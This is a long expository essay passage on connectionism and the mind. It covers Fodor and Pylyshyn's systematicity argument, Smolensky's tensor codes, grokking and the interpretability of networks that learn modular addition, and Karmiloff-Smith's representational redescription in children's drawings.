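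The weights normally start at random values, and a training procedure corrects them. Suppose the weight from Either to the output is 0.6. For the bits 0, 1 the output is then 0.6 when it should be 1, an error of 0.4. A simple rule changes each weight by the product of the error, the sending unit's activation and a fixed learning rate. With a rate of 0.5, the weight from Either rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the next output for the same bits is 0.8. The weight from Both does not change, because Both was off and contributed nothing to the error.

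Backpropagation extends this correction to the earlier weights. It calculates how much a small change in each hidden unit would have changed the output, gives that unit a proportional share of the error (for Either, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), and adjusts the weights leading into it. This works only if the hidden units respond gradually instead of switching on all at once. A network can succeed in training without finding the rule, as Thornton's parity experiments showed.

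The network uses the same few weights for every case. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought this superposed storage would leave no room for separate beliefs. Clark stresses another consequence in *Minimal Rationalism*, which is that similar contents tend to get similar patterns of activation, so the pattern for one thing carries information about how it relates to others. Written words lack this property, since "cat" looks more like "cab" than like "dog".

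### What the hidden units of NETtalk represent

Sejnowski and Rosenberg's NETtalk (1987) learned to pronounce English text. Its training examples paired written English with a code for the sounds, which a speech synthesiser could play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, recordings from different stages of training sound first like noise, then like babble, and then like English double-talk. By the end of training, the network pronounced both its training text and new text fairly well.

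Analysis of the hidden units showed that the network had learned to distinguish vowels from consonants. Vowels produced one characteristic pattern across all the hidden units and consonants produced another; no single unit stood for vowels. Nobody had given the network these two categories, but sorting letters this way helps with pronunciation.

This is a kind of structure that Block's table lacks, but it falls far short of a concept of a vowel. NETtalk uses the difference between vowels and consonants only for pronunciation, much as the brain in Evans's example uses the distance between the ears only to locate sounds. NETtalk could not count the vowels in a word or consider whether Finnish has more vowels than English.

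Jeff Elman's network (1991) had the harder task of predicting the next word in sentences made from 23 words. Some sentences had clauses inside clauses, as in "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs", where the verb must agree with "man" despite the two plural nouns in between. After each word, the network copied its hidden activations to a set of context units and fed them back in with the next word, which gave it a simple memory. Nobody can predict the exact next word, so Elman checked whether the network activated all the grammatically possible next words and no others. After intensive training, some of his networks did this perfectly, even for sentences outside the training set.

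### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that such networks could not be a good theory of the mind. They already knew that networks could learn many tasks. Their complaint was about something people never have to learn separately:

Critics argue that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They say the only good explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same inner parts, which mean the same in each. In their view, a network either has no such parts, and leaves systematicity unexplained, or has them because it implements a symbol system. They conclude that networks are either a bad theory of thinking or a theory of the hardware that thinking runs on.

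Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim about systematicity by comparing a speaker with somebody who has memorised a phrase book. You can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest, so a tourist might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has gaps like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think most animals don't either. It would be very odd if you could teach an animal to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but never one of a triangle larger than a square.

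The phrase book is an incomplete look-up table. Block's table is complete, so no gaps in its abilities would reveal that it is a table. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument therefore does not exclude it on the basis of what it can do. They seek to explain why creatures that have not memorised everything also lack such gaps, and their explanation is a hypothesis about how those creatures work.

Their explanation also requires the shared parts to contribute the same meaning wherever they occur, which is called compositionality. "Brown cow" is compositional because a brown cow is brown and a cow. "Kicked the bucket", in the sense of dying, is not compositional, so knowing what buckets are does not help anyone understand it. Reasoning depends on the same principle. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if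 "slower" means the same thing each time.

#### Why labels and scattered activity do not help

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the claim about networks with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A symbol machine writes the expression "A&B", which contains "A", and a single rule lets it detach a part from any expression of this form. In a simple network, one node stands for "A and B" and another for "A", and exciting the first excites the second. The first node's label contains the letter A, but the node itself does not contain the node for "A", and relabelling the nodes would not change how the network runs.

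So nothing prevents a network from making one such inference without the others, a gap that people do not have. It could infer "A" from "A and B and C" but not from "A and B". Fodor and Pylyshyn add that it might even make these inferences only from premises it had acquired on Tuesdays.

Spreading each node's job over many units does little to answer the charge, since a representation can be spread over many units and still have no meaningful parts. Representing a cup by features such as having a handle doesn't help either. Having a handle may be part of being a cup, but it is not part of the thought that Ana broke the cup in the way that the thought of Ana is.

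A defender of networks might give each person a separate feature for each role, such as one for Ana as the person acting and another for Ana as the person acted on. "Ana loves Ben and Carla hates Dev" would then activate features for Ana and Carla as the people acting, for Ben and Dev as the people acted on, and for loving and hating. But "Ana loves Dev and Carla hates Ben" would activate the same features. Adding a feature for every complete fact, such as Ana loving Ben, would distinguish the two sentences, but 100 people and 100 relations would require 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, features. A language can express the same facts with 200 words and a rule for combining them.

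The last possibility is to build symbols out of units and weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection to this, but they think such a network would implement a symbolic account of thought rather than compete with it. The electronic circuits of an ordinary computer are also a network of elements that pass signals to one another, and nobody concludes that its programs work by spreading excitation. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma in which a network either fails to explain systematicity and is inadequate, or succeeds by implementing a language of thought and is therefore no alternative to it.

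### How strong is the argument?

In a later exchange, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin admitted that a network could be trained to be systematic. But they objected that it could just as well be trained to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so its systematicity would be an accident. They thought systematicity should follow from the theory as a matter of natural law.

Several critics pointed out that symbol systems do not meet this standard either. A program can manipulate symbols and still accept "John loves Mary" but reject "Mary loves John", depending on its rules. In both symbol systems and networks, something else has to ensure that the two sentences are treated the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, by David Chalmers. If the argument applied to all networks, it would also apply to those that implement symbol systems, and to the brain,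 which is a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly make an exception for networks that implement symbol systems, which weakens this objection, but they then have to explain which networks count as mere implementations.

de Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, suspects that Fodor and Pylyshyn are really asking for something narrower than systematicity, which he calls digitality. If each scribe copies the previous scribe's letter A, small errors accumulate until nobody can read it. If each scribe only decides which letter of the alphabet was meant and writes a fresh one, the errors disappear at every step. A public language needs this protection because it passes through many people. De Sousa sees no reason to assume that processes inside one head need it too. The laws of nature are highly systematic, he observes, but they are not digital.

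One can also question how systematic people are. In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues point out that people easily decide whose age to check in a bar when the rule is that drinkers must be over 21, but do much worse when the same logical problem involves abstract items. They conclude that human thinking is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, but more systematic than early networks could explain. The example is good evidence that human reasoning isn't perfectly uniform, but it is weaker evidence against the claim about which thoughts people can have, because somebody who gets the abstract problem wrong has still understood the rule and its recombinations.

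So the argument gives reason to expect that human beings have some kind of reusable inner organisation, but it falls well short of proving that this organisation consists of symbols. It also does not set a condition that every possible believer must meet.

### Davies's demand for a common mechanism

Martin Davies made a demand that bears more directly on what it is to have a concept. His *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991) aims to show a tension between the research programme behind networks and our ordinary idea of ourselves as thinkers. He derives a language of thought from that ordinary idea.

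Suppose Ana thinks that the liquid in the jug is milk and concludes that it will go off. She reasons the same way about the liquid in the bottle and in the saucepan. On Davies's view, if she is using one concept of milk, it cannot be a coincidence that she makes all these inferences, and a single mechanism in her must explain them. But a single mechanism can respond to all three thoughts only if the inner states behind them share something that triggers it. A component that recurs in each thought about milk and triggers the same inferences each time functions as a word in an inner language.

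Some networks seem to lack such a component. The network theorist Paul Smolensky suggested that a network would represent coffee differently in "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee". If a network's representation of milk also varied with the container, Ana's three thoughts might share no component. Davies would then conclude that our ordinary description of her and the scientific description of the network cannot both be right. He discusses whether this would threaten the existence of beliefs.

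Both steps of the argument can be questioned. A mechanism can respond to three states only if they share some property, but this property might just be that their activations all lie in a certain region, which is much less than a separate symbol. Anyone who agrees with Clark that a concept is a bundle of skills will reject the requirement of a single mechanism at the start.

Davies's criterion also risks treating distributed networks like look-up tables, since neither has a separate, recurring symbol for milk. That would be strange, because the table has independent entries for the jug, the bottle and the saucepan, whereas a trained network uses the same weights for all three. Correcting the network about the jug may therefore change what it does about the saucepan. We could repair the criterion by allowing a single physical basis to support many dispositions at once. But the weights that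 serve thoughts about milk also serve thoughts about tea, so the test would be too easy to pass unless we also had to find something that affects all the thoughts about milk and leaves most others alone.

### Structure without separate symbols

Smolensky accepted that thoughts have structure and tried to build it into networks without placing symbols side by side. Replying to Fodor and Pylyshyn in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) cite several such attempts and object that the disagreement can't be about structured representation as such.

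In Smolensky's method, the tensor product, each person and each role has its own list of numbers. To represent a person in a role, the network multiplies every number in the person's list by every number in the role's list. To represent a whole thought, it adds the results together. Suppose the codes are as follows:

> Ana = (1, 2)  Ben = (3, 1)
> lover = (1, 1)  loved = (1, −1)

Ana as lover is then (1, 1, 2, 2), and Ben as loved is (3, −3, 1, −1). Adding them gives a code for the thought that Ana loves Ben:

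> Ana loves Ben = (4, −2, 3, 1)

The same method gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for the thought that Ben loves Ana, so the two thoughts have different codes. We can also recover who loves whom. To find the lover in the first thought, we split its code into two pairs, multiply each pair number by number by the code for the lover role, add the two products, and halve the sum. The first pair gives (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, which together make Ana's code. Using the code for the loved role instead gives (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3 and (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, which make Ben's.

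No single one of the four numbers stands for Ana or for Ben. If a sentence has to contain its words whenever it occurs, as Tim van Gelder proposed, this code is not a sentence. Yet changing Ana's code to (1, 5) would change every thought about her, in either role, and no thought that is only about Ben. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, the core claim of such work is that networks can have a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to it, without being symbol systems of the older kind.

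A critic can object that Ana's code is not actually present in the sum and so cannot cause anything. It appears only when somebody extracts it. If the network had to extract it before every inference, it would be working with symbols after all.

#### Chalmers's experiment

Chalmers's 1990 experiment answers this objection. He used two networks. One learned to compress a sentence, together with its grammatical structure, into a single fixed-length pattern of activation, and to unpack the pattern again. The other learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into the pattern for the passive, "Michael is loved by John", without unpacking the sentence to find John and Michael. It could still convert sentences it had not been trained on, and the first network could unpack the results.

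Turning an active sentence into a passive one depends on structure, because the network has to treat the person who loves and the person who is loved differently, whoever they are. Chalmers's result is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a process can respond to the parts of a representation only by first taking it apart. The sentences were short and had one simple form, so the result is much weaker evidence that the method could handle a whole language. Since Chalmers supplied the grammatical structure during training, the experiment also does not show that a network would learn that structure without being given it.

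### Where systematicity might come from

Clark thought that a network might acquire systematicity because what it learns about is itself systematic. If a child encounters dogs chasing cats and cats chasing dogs, and hears people talk about both, she has reason to develop representations of them that can be recombined. Public language would be especially helpful for this, since the same words recur in different positions.

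In *Minimal Rationalism*, Clark describes how much the order of training can matter. A network failed at one of Elman's grammar problems when it received all the sentences at once. It succeeded when the sentences came in batches, because what it learned from each batch made the next one easier. Elman got the same effect with mixed sentences by giving the network a short memory that gradually grew, so that it could learn only short, simple structures at first and later build on them. In both cases, the network learned with the help of a schedule but without being given any grammatical symbols.

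In *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, a commentary on Clark, Chalmers agreed with him that how a network arranges its representations is important. He proposed that networks could have a deeper kind of systematicity than symbol systems do. The sentence "John loves Mary" has parts, but the symbol for John has none, so its form doesn't indicate whether John is more like Bill or more like an elephant. In a network that classifies animals, each animal has a pattern with inner structure, and the patterns for cats and dogs are more alike than those for cats and elephants.

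Suppose such a network has learned about cats, mice and elephants, and is then given a hamster as input. It will probably represent the hamster with a pattern close to the one for a mouse, and so treat it more or less correctly. A symbol system would need a new symbol and a set of rules for it. Generalizing in this way is a real advantage, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for the ability to recombine the parts of a thought. A learner can extend what it has learned about mice to hamsters without being able to turn "the hamster chased the mouse" into "the mouse chased the hamster". Deep systematicity explains why similar things get similar treatment, as the learned features did for the example-based models, but it doesn't explain recombination.

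Chalmers was also sceptical that learning alone would be enough. He thought backpropagation depends too heavily on direct associations between inputs and outputs, and he had heard of as many failures as successes with carefully ordered lessons. Almost every environment has trees to the left of lakes and lakes to the left of trees, so evolution could have built in some readiness to recombine such elements. That would be safer than leaving each animal to struggle to learn such a vital ability. This seems more plausible than either extreme, but it weakens the case for networks as such, because the explanation depends on whatever evolution built in.

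### Can networks handle familiar words in new roles?

Robert Hadley made the dispute easier to test by distinguishing degrees of systematicity. A network can fairly easily recognise "Mary loves John" without having trained on that sentence if both names appeared in both positions during training. Strong systematicity requires it to succeed even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training.

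This is difficult because of the learning rule. Suppose a network has a separate input unit for each word in each position. If "Mary" never occurs as a subject, the unit for "Mary" in the subject position is always off. The correction to each of its outgoing weights is then always zero, as it was for Both in the example above, so the weights stay at their random starting values. According to *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, standard networks cannot be strongly systematic when each constituent has such an isolated code, and giving similar constituents similar codes in advance does not solve the problem in general.

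Other designs did better. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder noted that researchers had offered many networks as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but that it was generally unclear whether the networks did answer them. They claimed to have achieved strong systematicity themselves, though Hadley considered their result a borderline case at best. Jansen and Watter (2012) gave their networks codes that reflected how each word's object looks or feels, and the networks then accurately classified the grammar of sentences containing words that had never appeared in training. A child learning a new word often has such information too, so giving it to the networks seems fair. O'Reilly and colleagues describe a model of interacting brain areas that can process items in roles in which it has never encountered them, which they say most other networks cannot do.

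McLaughlin and Ted Warfield raised a different doubt in *The Allure of Connectionism Reexamined* (1994). Enthusiasts often said that networks were far better than symbol systems at recognising patterns and learning to do so. McLaughlin and Warfield replied that older symbolic pattern recognisers did comparably well and learned faster. If so, a network's success at classification does not by itself show that minds are networks. This does not affect Chalmers's experiment, because he was testing whether a process could use structure without extracting symbols, not comparing speed or accuracy.

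#### Lake and Baroni's invented languages

The best-known later test is by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They had earlier found that networks that had learned what "walk twice" and "jump" meant often failed on "jump twice". In the new experiment, people saw a few examples from an invented language, where some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. When asked to interpret new combinations, they gave exactly the right answer about 80 per cent of the time.

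Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of such puzzles and changed the meanings of the words from one puzzle to the next, so memorising them did not help. The network had to work out the meanings from the examples in each puzzle and combine them. On new puzzles it was about as accurate as the people and made similar kinds of mistakes. But it failed on commands that required longer outputs than any it had practised, whereas a person who had understood "three times" would have little trouble with them.

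This result fits Clark's suggestion that a learner can become systematic if its training rewards systematicity. It does not satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin, because the same network with different training would have had gaps. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) replies that such networks manage these tasks only under a very narrow version of the training set-up, and that no network has yet learned to recombine as people do. *The best game in town* also defends symbols, arguing that the evidence for language-like structures in the mind has grown stronger as the science has advanced.

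### Do such networks pass the generality test?

On the behavioural reading, the answer depends on the network and on how much recombination we demand, as we would expect from Clapp and Duhau. Elman's network handled new sentences made from familiar words, and Lake and Baroni's handled new combinations of words that had only just been introduced. A network with isolated codes can fail as soon as a familiar name appears in a new role. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a system can be made of units and weights and still have such gaps, but the gaps are not inevitable.

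Smolensky's code also seems to pass the test on the structural reading. Ana's code contributes in the same way to every thought about her, so the ability to represent Ana helps explain the ability to represent that she loves Ben and that he loves her. Heck asked for this kind of explanation, which does not require Ana's symbol to have its own place. Only those who insist on inner sentences have to say that Smolensky's code fails. However, the designer chose the codes and the roles, just as someone had to cut up the drawings before the example-based learner could recombine them.

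Good performance doesn't show whether a trained network has the relevant inner structure. Lake and Baroni's network might use a reusable code for each word, or it might use a collection of shortcuts that happen to work for short commands. Its failure on longer commands is some reason to suspect shortcuts. One test is to alter whatever seems to stand for a word inside the network and see whether its answers change for every sentence that contains the word, and for no others.

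## A network that first memorises sums and then computes them

Researchers have altered the insides of networks in this way after training them on a very simple kind of arithmetic called modular addition. It works like adding hours on a clock, which starts again after 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Any number can replace 12, and that number is called the modulus. With modulus 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. There are only 49 possible sums, so a system could get all of them right by storing 49 answers or by adding. Some networks do something like each of these at different times in a single training run.

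### Late success on unseen cases

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small Transformers on part of the table for an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols gave no indication that 8 comes after 7. The network had to learn about each number from the examples that contained it, a bit like filling in a Sudoku.

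In the most dramatic run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of its training cases right in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of getting the rest right until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to master them. After 10,000 steps, it resembled Thornton's parity networks, which fitted their training strings but failed on the one he left out. Anyone who had stopped the run then would have concluded that it, too, had only memorised.

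Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking", a slang word for understanding something thoroughly. Grokking did not always happen. The network never generalised on one more complicated operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen cases tended to rise together.

The delay is poor evidence of a flash of insight, although the name "grokking" suggests one. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from the arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, a statistical method not generally thought to involve understanding.

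### Numbers as points on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network does after the delay. They used addition modulo 113, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and trained a single-layer Transformer on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830 sums. It soon got these right, and after around 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

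The finished network treats the numbers as hours on a clock face. It turns each number into an angle, but represents the angle by the position of a point on a circle, which takes two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. The network therefore computes two trigonometric identities:

> cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*
>
> sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

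With modulus 7, each step round the circle is 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°. This puts 5 at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. For 5 + 4, the identities give:

> cosine: (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22
>
> sine: (−0.97 × −0.90) + (−0.22 × −0.43) = 0.97

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2.

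The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and the others score less, but on a single circle the candidates next to the right answer score almost as high. The network separates them more clearly by adding up the scores from several circles with steps of different lengths. In the table, each step on circle B is twice as long as on circle A.

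| Candidate | Circle A | Circle B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With circle A alone, the answer 2 beats the next-best answer by 0.38, and with both circles it wins by 1.60. Extra circles matter more with modulus 113, because the best wrong answer on a single circle scores about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda's network used five circles.

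### Removing the circles

Modulus 113 allows 56 circles, each with a different step length. Nanda and colleagues removed each circle's contribution to the network's scores in turn. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger, and removing all five reduced the network to guessing. Removing the other 51 did no harm. When the researchers kept only the contributions that their account predicted from the five circles, the error fell by 70 per cent.

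They also found that a simple formula involving only one circle described 433 of the 512 hidden units well. When they replaced these units' activations with the formula's values, accuracy did not change. This is better evidence that the network uses the circles than finding them in the weights, since a pattern can be present in a network without contributing to its answers.

### How one method replaced the other

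The same tests work on copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and made no use of the five circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers hardly changed, and it still got the training sums right and the others wrong. But removing the five circles now damaged its answers to the training sums, and the damage grew as training went on, because the network was gradually switching to a different method for the same sums. Accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while the network was losing the rest of its memorised answers.

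Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The circles need smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so the shrinking favours them. With less weight decay the change took longer, and without it, or some similar restraint, their networks never got the unseen sums right. But weight decay can't be the full explanation, because the most dramatic run by Power and colleagues didn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still treats the case as the most complete demonstration of how to follow a mechanism while it forms. It also reports support for the idea that the two methods compete. In 2023, Varma and colleagues correctly predicted from this idea that a network could lose its ability to generalise after acquiring it.

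*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) suggests that the later method starts to form even sooner. Swaroop trained a simpler network on sums with modulus 97 and examined it when it had just memorised its training sums. It got none of the unseen sums right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then built a new network from perfectly regular waves, keeping only the frequency and starting point of the main wave in each hidden unit's weights. The new network got 85 per cent of the unseen sums right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 per cent, so the trained weights must already have contained much of the solution.

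Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has, which seems too strong to me. Someone who knew what the solution looks like gave the rebuilt network its regular waves, and the original network could not use what its weights contained. The result also comes from a single-author preprint on one task and one type of network. Still, it supports the claim that the sudden improvement comes at the end of a gradual process.

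### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and argued that very similar networks use a different one. They trained Transformers with modulus 59. A Transformer's attention mechanism normally lets it vary how much each symbol affects the result, and it can use this to multiply. In some of the networks, they fixed the attention mechanism. According to Zhong and colleagues, these networks averaged the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the example with modulus 7, the point halfway between 5 and 4 lies in the direction 231.4°. Doubling that gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, so the answer is again 2. They called this method the Pizza because the answer depends on which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in.

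The Pizza method works less well when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre and its direction is hard to read. With modulus 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but the midpoint of 0 and 3 is only 0.22 from it. The Pizza networks scored the right answer lower for such pairs, but still got the sums right because they used several circles. When the researchers cut two typical networks down to three circles each, the Clock network still got every sum right and the Pizza network got 91.4 per cent right.

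Both gave the right answer to all 3,481 sums when undamaged. In Berkeley's terms they were weakly equivalent, like the pupil and the calculator, and their differences appeared only in how strongly they favoured an answer and in how damage affected them. Some networks used other methods. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer Transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the rest mostly unexplained.

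Researchers now dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of trained networks, analysing all the hidden units that belong to one circle as a group. In both types, the signals reaching these units formed the disc produced by adding the two points, as in the Pizza. This was true even of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were correct about the circles and the final scores but need to revise their account of the steps in between.

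McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that all these networks use one method when described abstractly enough. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle favours a group of candidate answers, and only the right answer belongs to every group. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a related description, in which the hidden units take a majority vote.

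The dispute isn't over, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still checks networks trained by other learning rules against the trigonometric account. The dispute matters for the structure view because anyone who says that two systems must work in the same way has to say how finely to describe their workings. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can run the same search algorithm but store the data differently. On their description, networks that differ in detail can be alike in what they compute and how.

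### Same answers, different workings

Nanda's network gives the same answers to its training sums after 1,400 passes as after 14,000. Its answers to unseen sums show whether it has memorised or is adding, just as a sixth question did for the two pupils. So the case is no objection to the behaviour-only view, which counts possible behaviour as well as actual behaviour.

This case supports an evidential role for structure. After 5,000 passes, the network's answers looked like those of a system that had only memorised, but part of the mechanism behind its later success was already present and growing. Someone who knew what to look for could have expected the improvement. However, Nanda and colleagues knew which circles to look for only because they had studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the improvement would come.

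A network's structure can also mislead. Swaroop trained some networks with 30 per cent of the labels replaced by wrong ones. These networks got 0.4 per cent of the unseen sums right, while the regular versions built from their weights got 95.8 per cent. Anyone who found the waves in one of these networks and assumed that it was using them would have been badly wrong about its behaviour.

To test the constitutive role, we need two systems that would give the same answers to every question. Block's table was too big to fit in the universe, but a table for addition modulo 113 needs only 12,769 entries. It would give the same answers as any network that had learned the sums perfectly. But the network must reuse one structure for all the sums, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, while the table can treat each sum separately. It seems natural to say that the network adds and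 the table only looks up answers.

That verdict is about adding, though. To calculate is to reach an answer in a certain way, so whether a system calculates depends on its inner workings. The two views disagree about whether belief also depends on them. This pair of systems cannot settle that disagreement, because there is no good reason to think that either of them believes anything.

### Does the network believe that 5 + 4 = 2?

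One reason for doubt is that nothing in the network makes its states about addition. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96, with the symbols renamed. The same is true of multiplying modulo 7 and adding modulo 6. For example, 6 × 4 = 3 modulo 7, since 24 is 3 more than 21. We can write each of these numbers as a power of 3 modulo 7, with 6 as 3³, 4 as 3⁴ and 3 as 3¹. If we replace the numbers with their exponents, the product becomes the sum 3 + 4 = 1 modulo 6.

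*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication do turn it into addition in this way. Earlier researchers had thought these networks used a different, messier method, because they had analysed the networks with a tool suited to addition. So whether we call the task adding or multiplying depends on the designer's labels, which the network has no access to. The network is like Dennett's thermostat, which could do quite different jobs unchanged.

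The network also passes the generality test only in a very limited sense. While it relies on memory, it may get 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 right but 3 + 2 wrong. Once it computes sums, it represents each number by the same points on the same circles in every sum, so it passes the test for sums even on the structural reading. But it can only add one number to another. It has no way to represent that 3 is odd or that 3 is smaller than 5.

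Thousands of the network's answers to unseen sums change from wrong to right because a method that fits the training sums, and needs smaller weights, also happens to work for the unseen ones. This looks more like discovering one's own mistakes than anything Network A did, so the network may seem to do better on the normative test. But the training procedure doesn't use the unseen sums or their right answers, and the network keeps no record of its earlier answers.

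We also wouldn't gain much from the intentional stance. As with a pocket calculator, we can predict the finished network's answer by adding the two numbers, and the prediction is no better if we also say that the network believes the result.

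## Children and networks that re-describe what they already know

Researchers who study an adding network can find circles in its weights, but the network can use those circles only to add. Young children may be similarly limited in some of their skills. A four-year-old who draws people easily may be unable to draw one with hands on the ends of the legs, though she knows what hands and legs are. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that children can at first use the knowledge in a skill only to perform that skill, and that the mind later recodes it for use elsewhere. She called this process representational redescription. In *The Cognizer's Innards*, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) consider what a neural network would need to do the same.

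### Three levels of the same knowledge

Suppose Carla has learned to tie her shoes. At the implicit level, she has a routine that works only as a whole, so if someone interrupts her, she has to start again. At the next level, the steps are separate, and she may use the first half of the routine to tie a ribbon, though she couldn't tell you how she did it. At the third level, she is conscious of the steps and can explain them to her brother. She keeps all three versions, so she can still tie her shoes without thinking.

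Clark and Karmiloff-Smith describe knowledge at the implicit level as being in the system but "not yet knowledge to the system". In *Learning & Labeling*, a commentary in the same journal issue, Dennett (1993) compares this with a newly hatched cuckoo that pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Pushing them out makes excellent evolutionary sense, but the chick has no idea why it does this.

A skill can look the same before and after redescription. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, recalls one of Karmiloff-Smith's French examples. A child first says *un mouchoir* correctly, whether she means "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Later she may mistakenly say *un de mouchoir* when she means exactly one, and later still she goes back to *un mouchoir*. Karmiloff-Smith thought that the first and last stages rest on different representations. The difference shows in storytelling,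 where only the older child can plan how she refers to things across the whole story.

On this theory, a child begins to redescribe a skill because she has mastered it, not because she keeps failing. Standard training, by contrast, changes a network's weights less as its errors shrink. The adding network kept changing after it had mastered its training sums, but this only gave it a better way of adding.

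### A man that does not exist

The best-known evidence comes from drawings. For *Constraints on representational change* (1990), Karmiloff-Smith asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist, and to do the same for a man and an animal. Drawing the nonexistent versions forced them to alter a routine that normally ran smoothly.

The younger children, aged 4 to 6, typically left parts out or changed their size or shape. *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* gives the examples of a house without windows or a door and one with oval windows. Children aged 8 to 10 also moved parts, turned them round, and added parts from other kinds of things, such as wings on a house or a horse's legs on a man.

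The younger children might have been able to draw such things but not thought of it. To check, Karmiloff-Smith asked children aged 4 to 6 to draw a man with two heads, according to Dartnall in *AI, Creativity, Representational Redescription, Intentionality, Mental Life*. Many drew a man, added a second head, and then gave that head its own body and legs. She had given them the idea, but drawing a head seemed to set off the rest of the routine.

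Karmiloff-Smith's first explanation was that young children draw by running through a fixed sequence of movements. Later experiments count against this. Spensley and Taylor, in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility* (1999), compared children's drawings of a normal man, a strange man and a man with a beard, and interrupted some children as they drew. Young children could make changes in the middle of a drawing, and they drew the parts in a less rigid order than the theory predicted. *Development of graphic formulas for the depiction of familiar objects* notes that Karmiloff-Smith revised the claim in 1992.

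*Children's representation of specialized skilled movements* goes further and describes her hypothesis as disproved. It cites evidence that children remember what a drawing should look like and may vary the order of their strokes considerably between attempts. *Evaluation Using Polar Coordinate of the Representation of Movement in the Drawings* reports a study that found no completely rigid procedure at ages 4 to 6 and suggested that rigidity does not predict how well children can alter their drawings.

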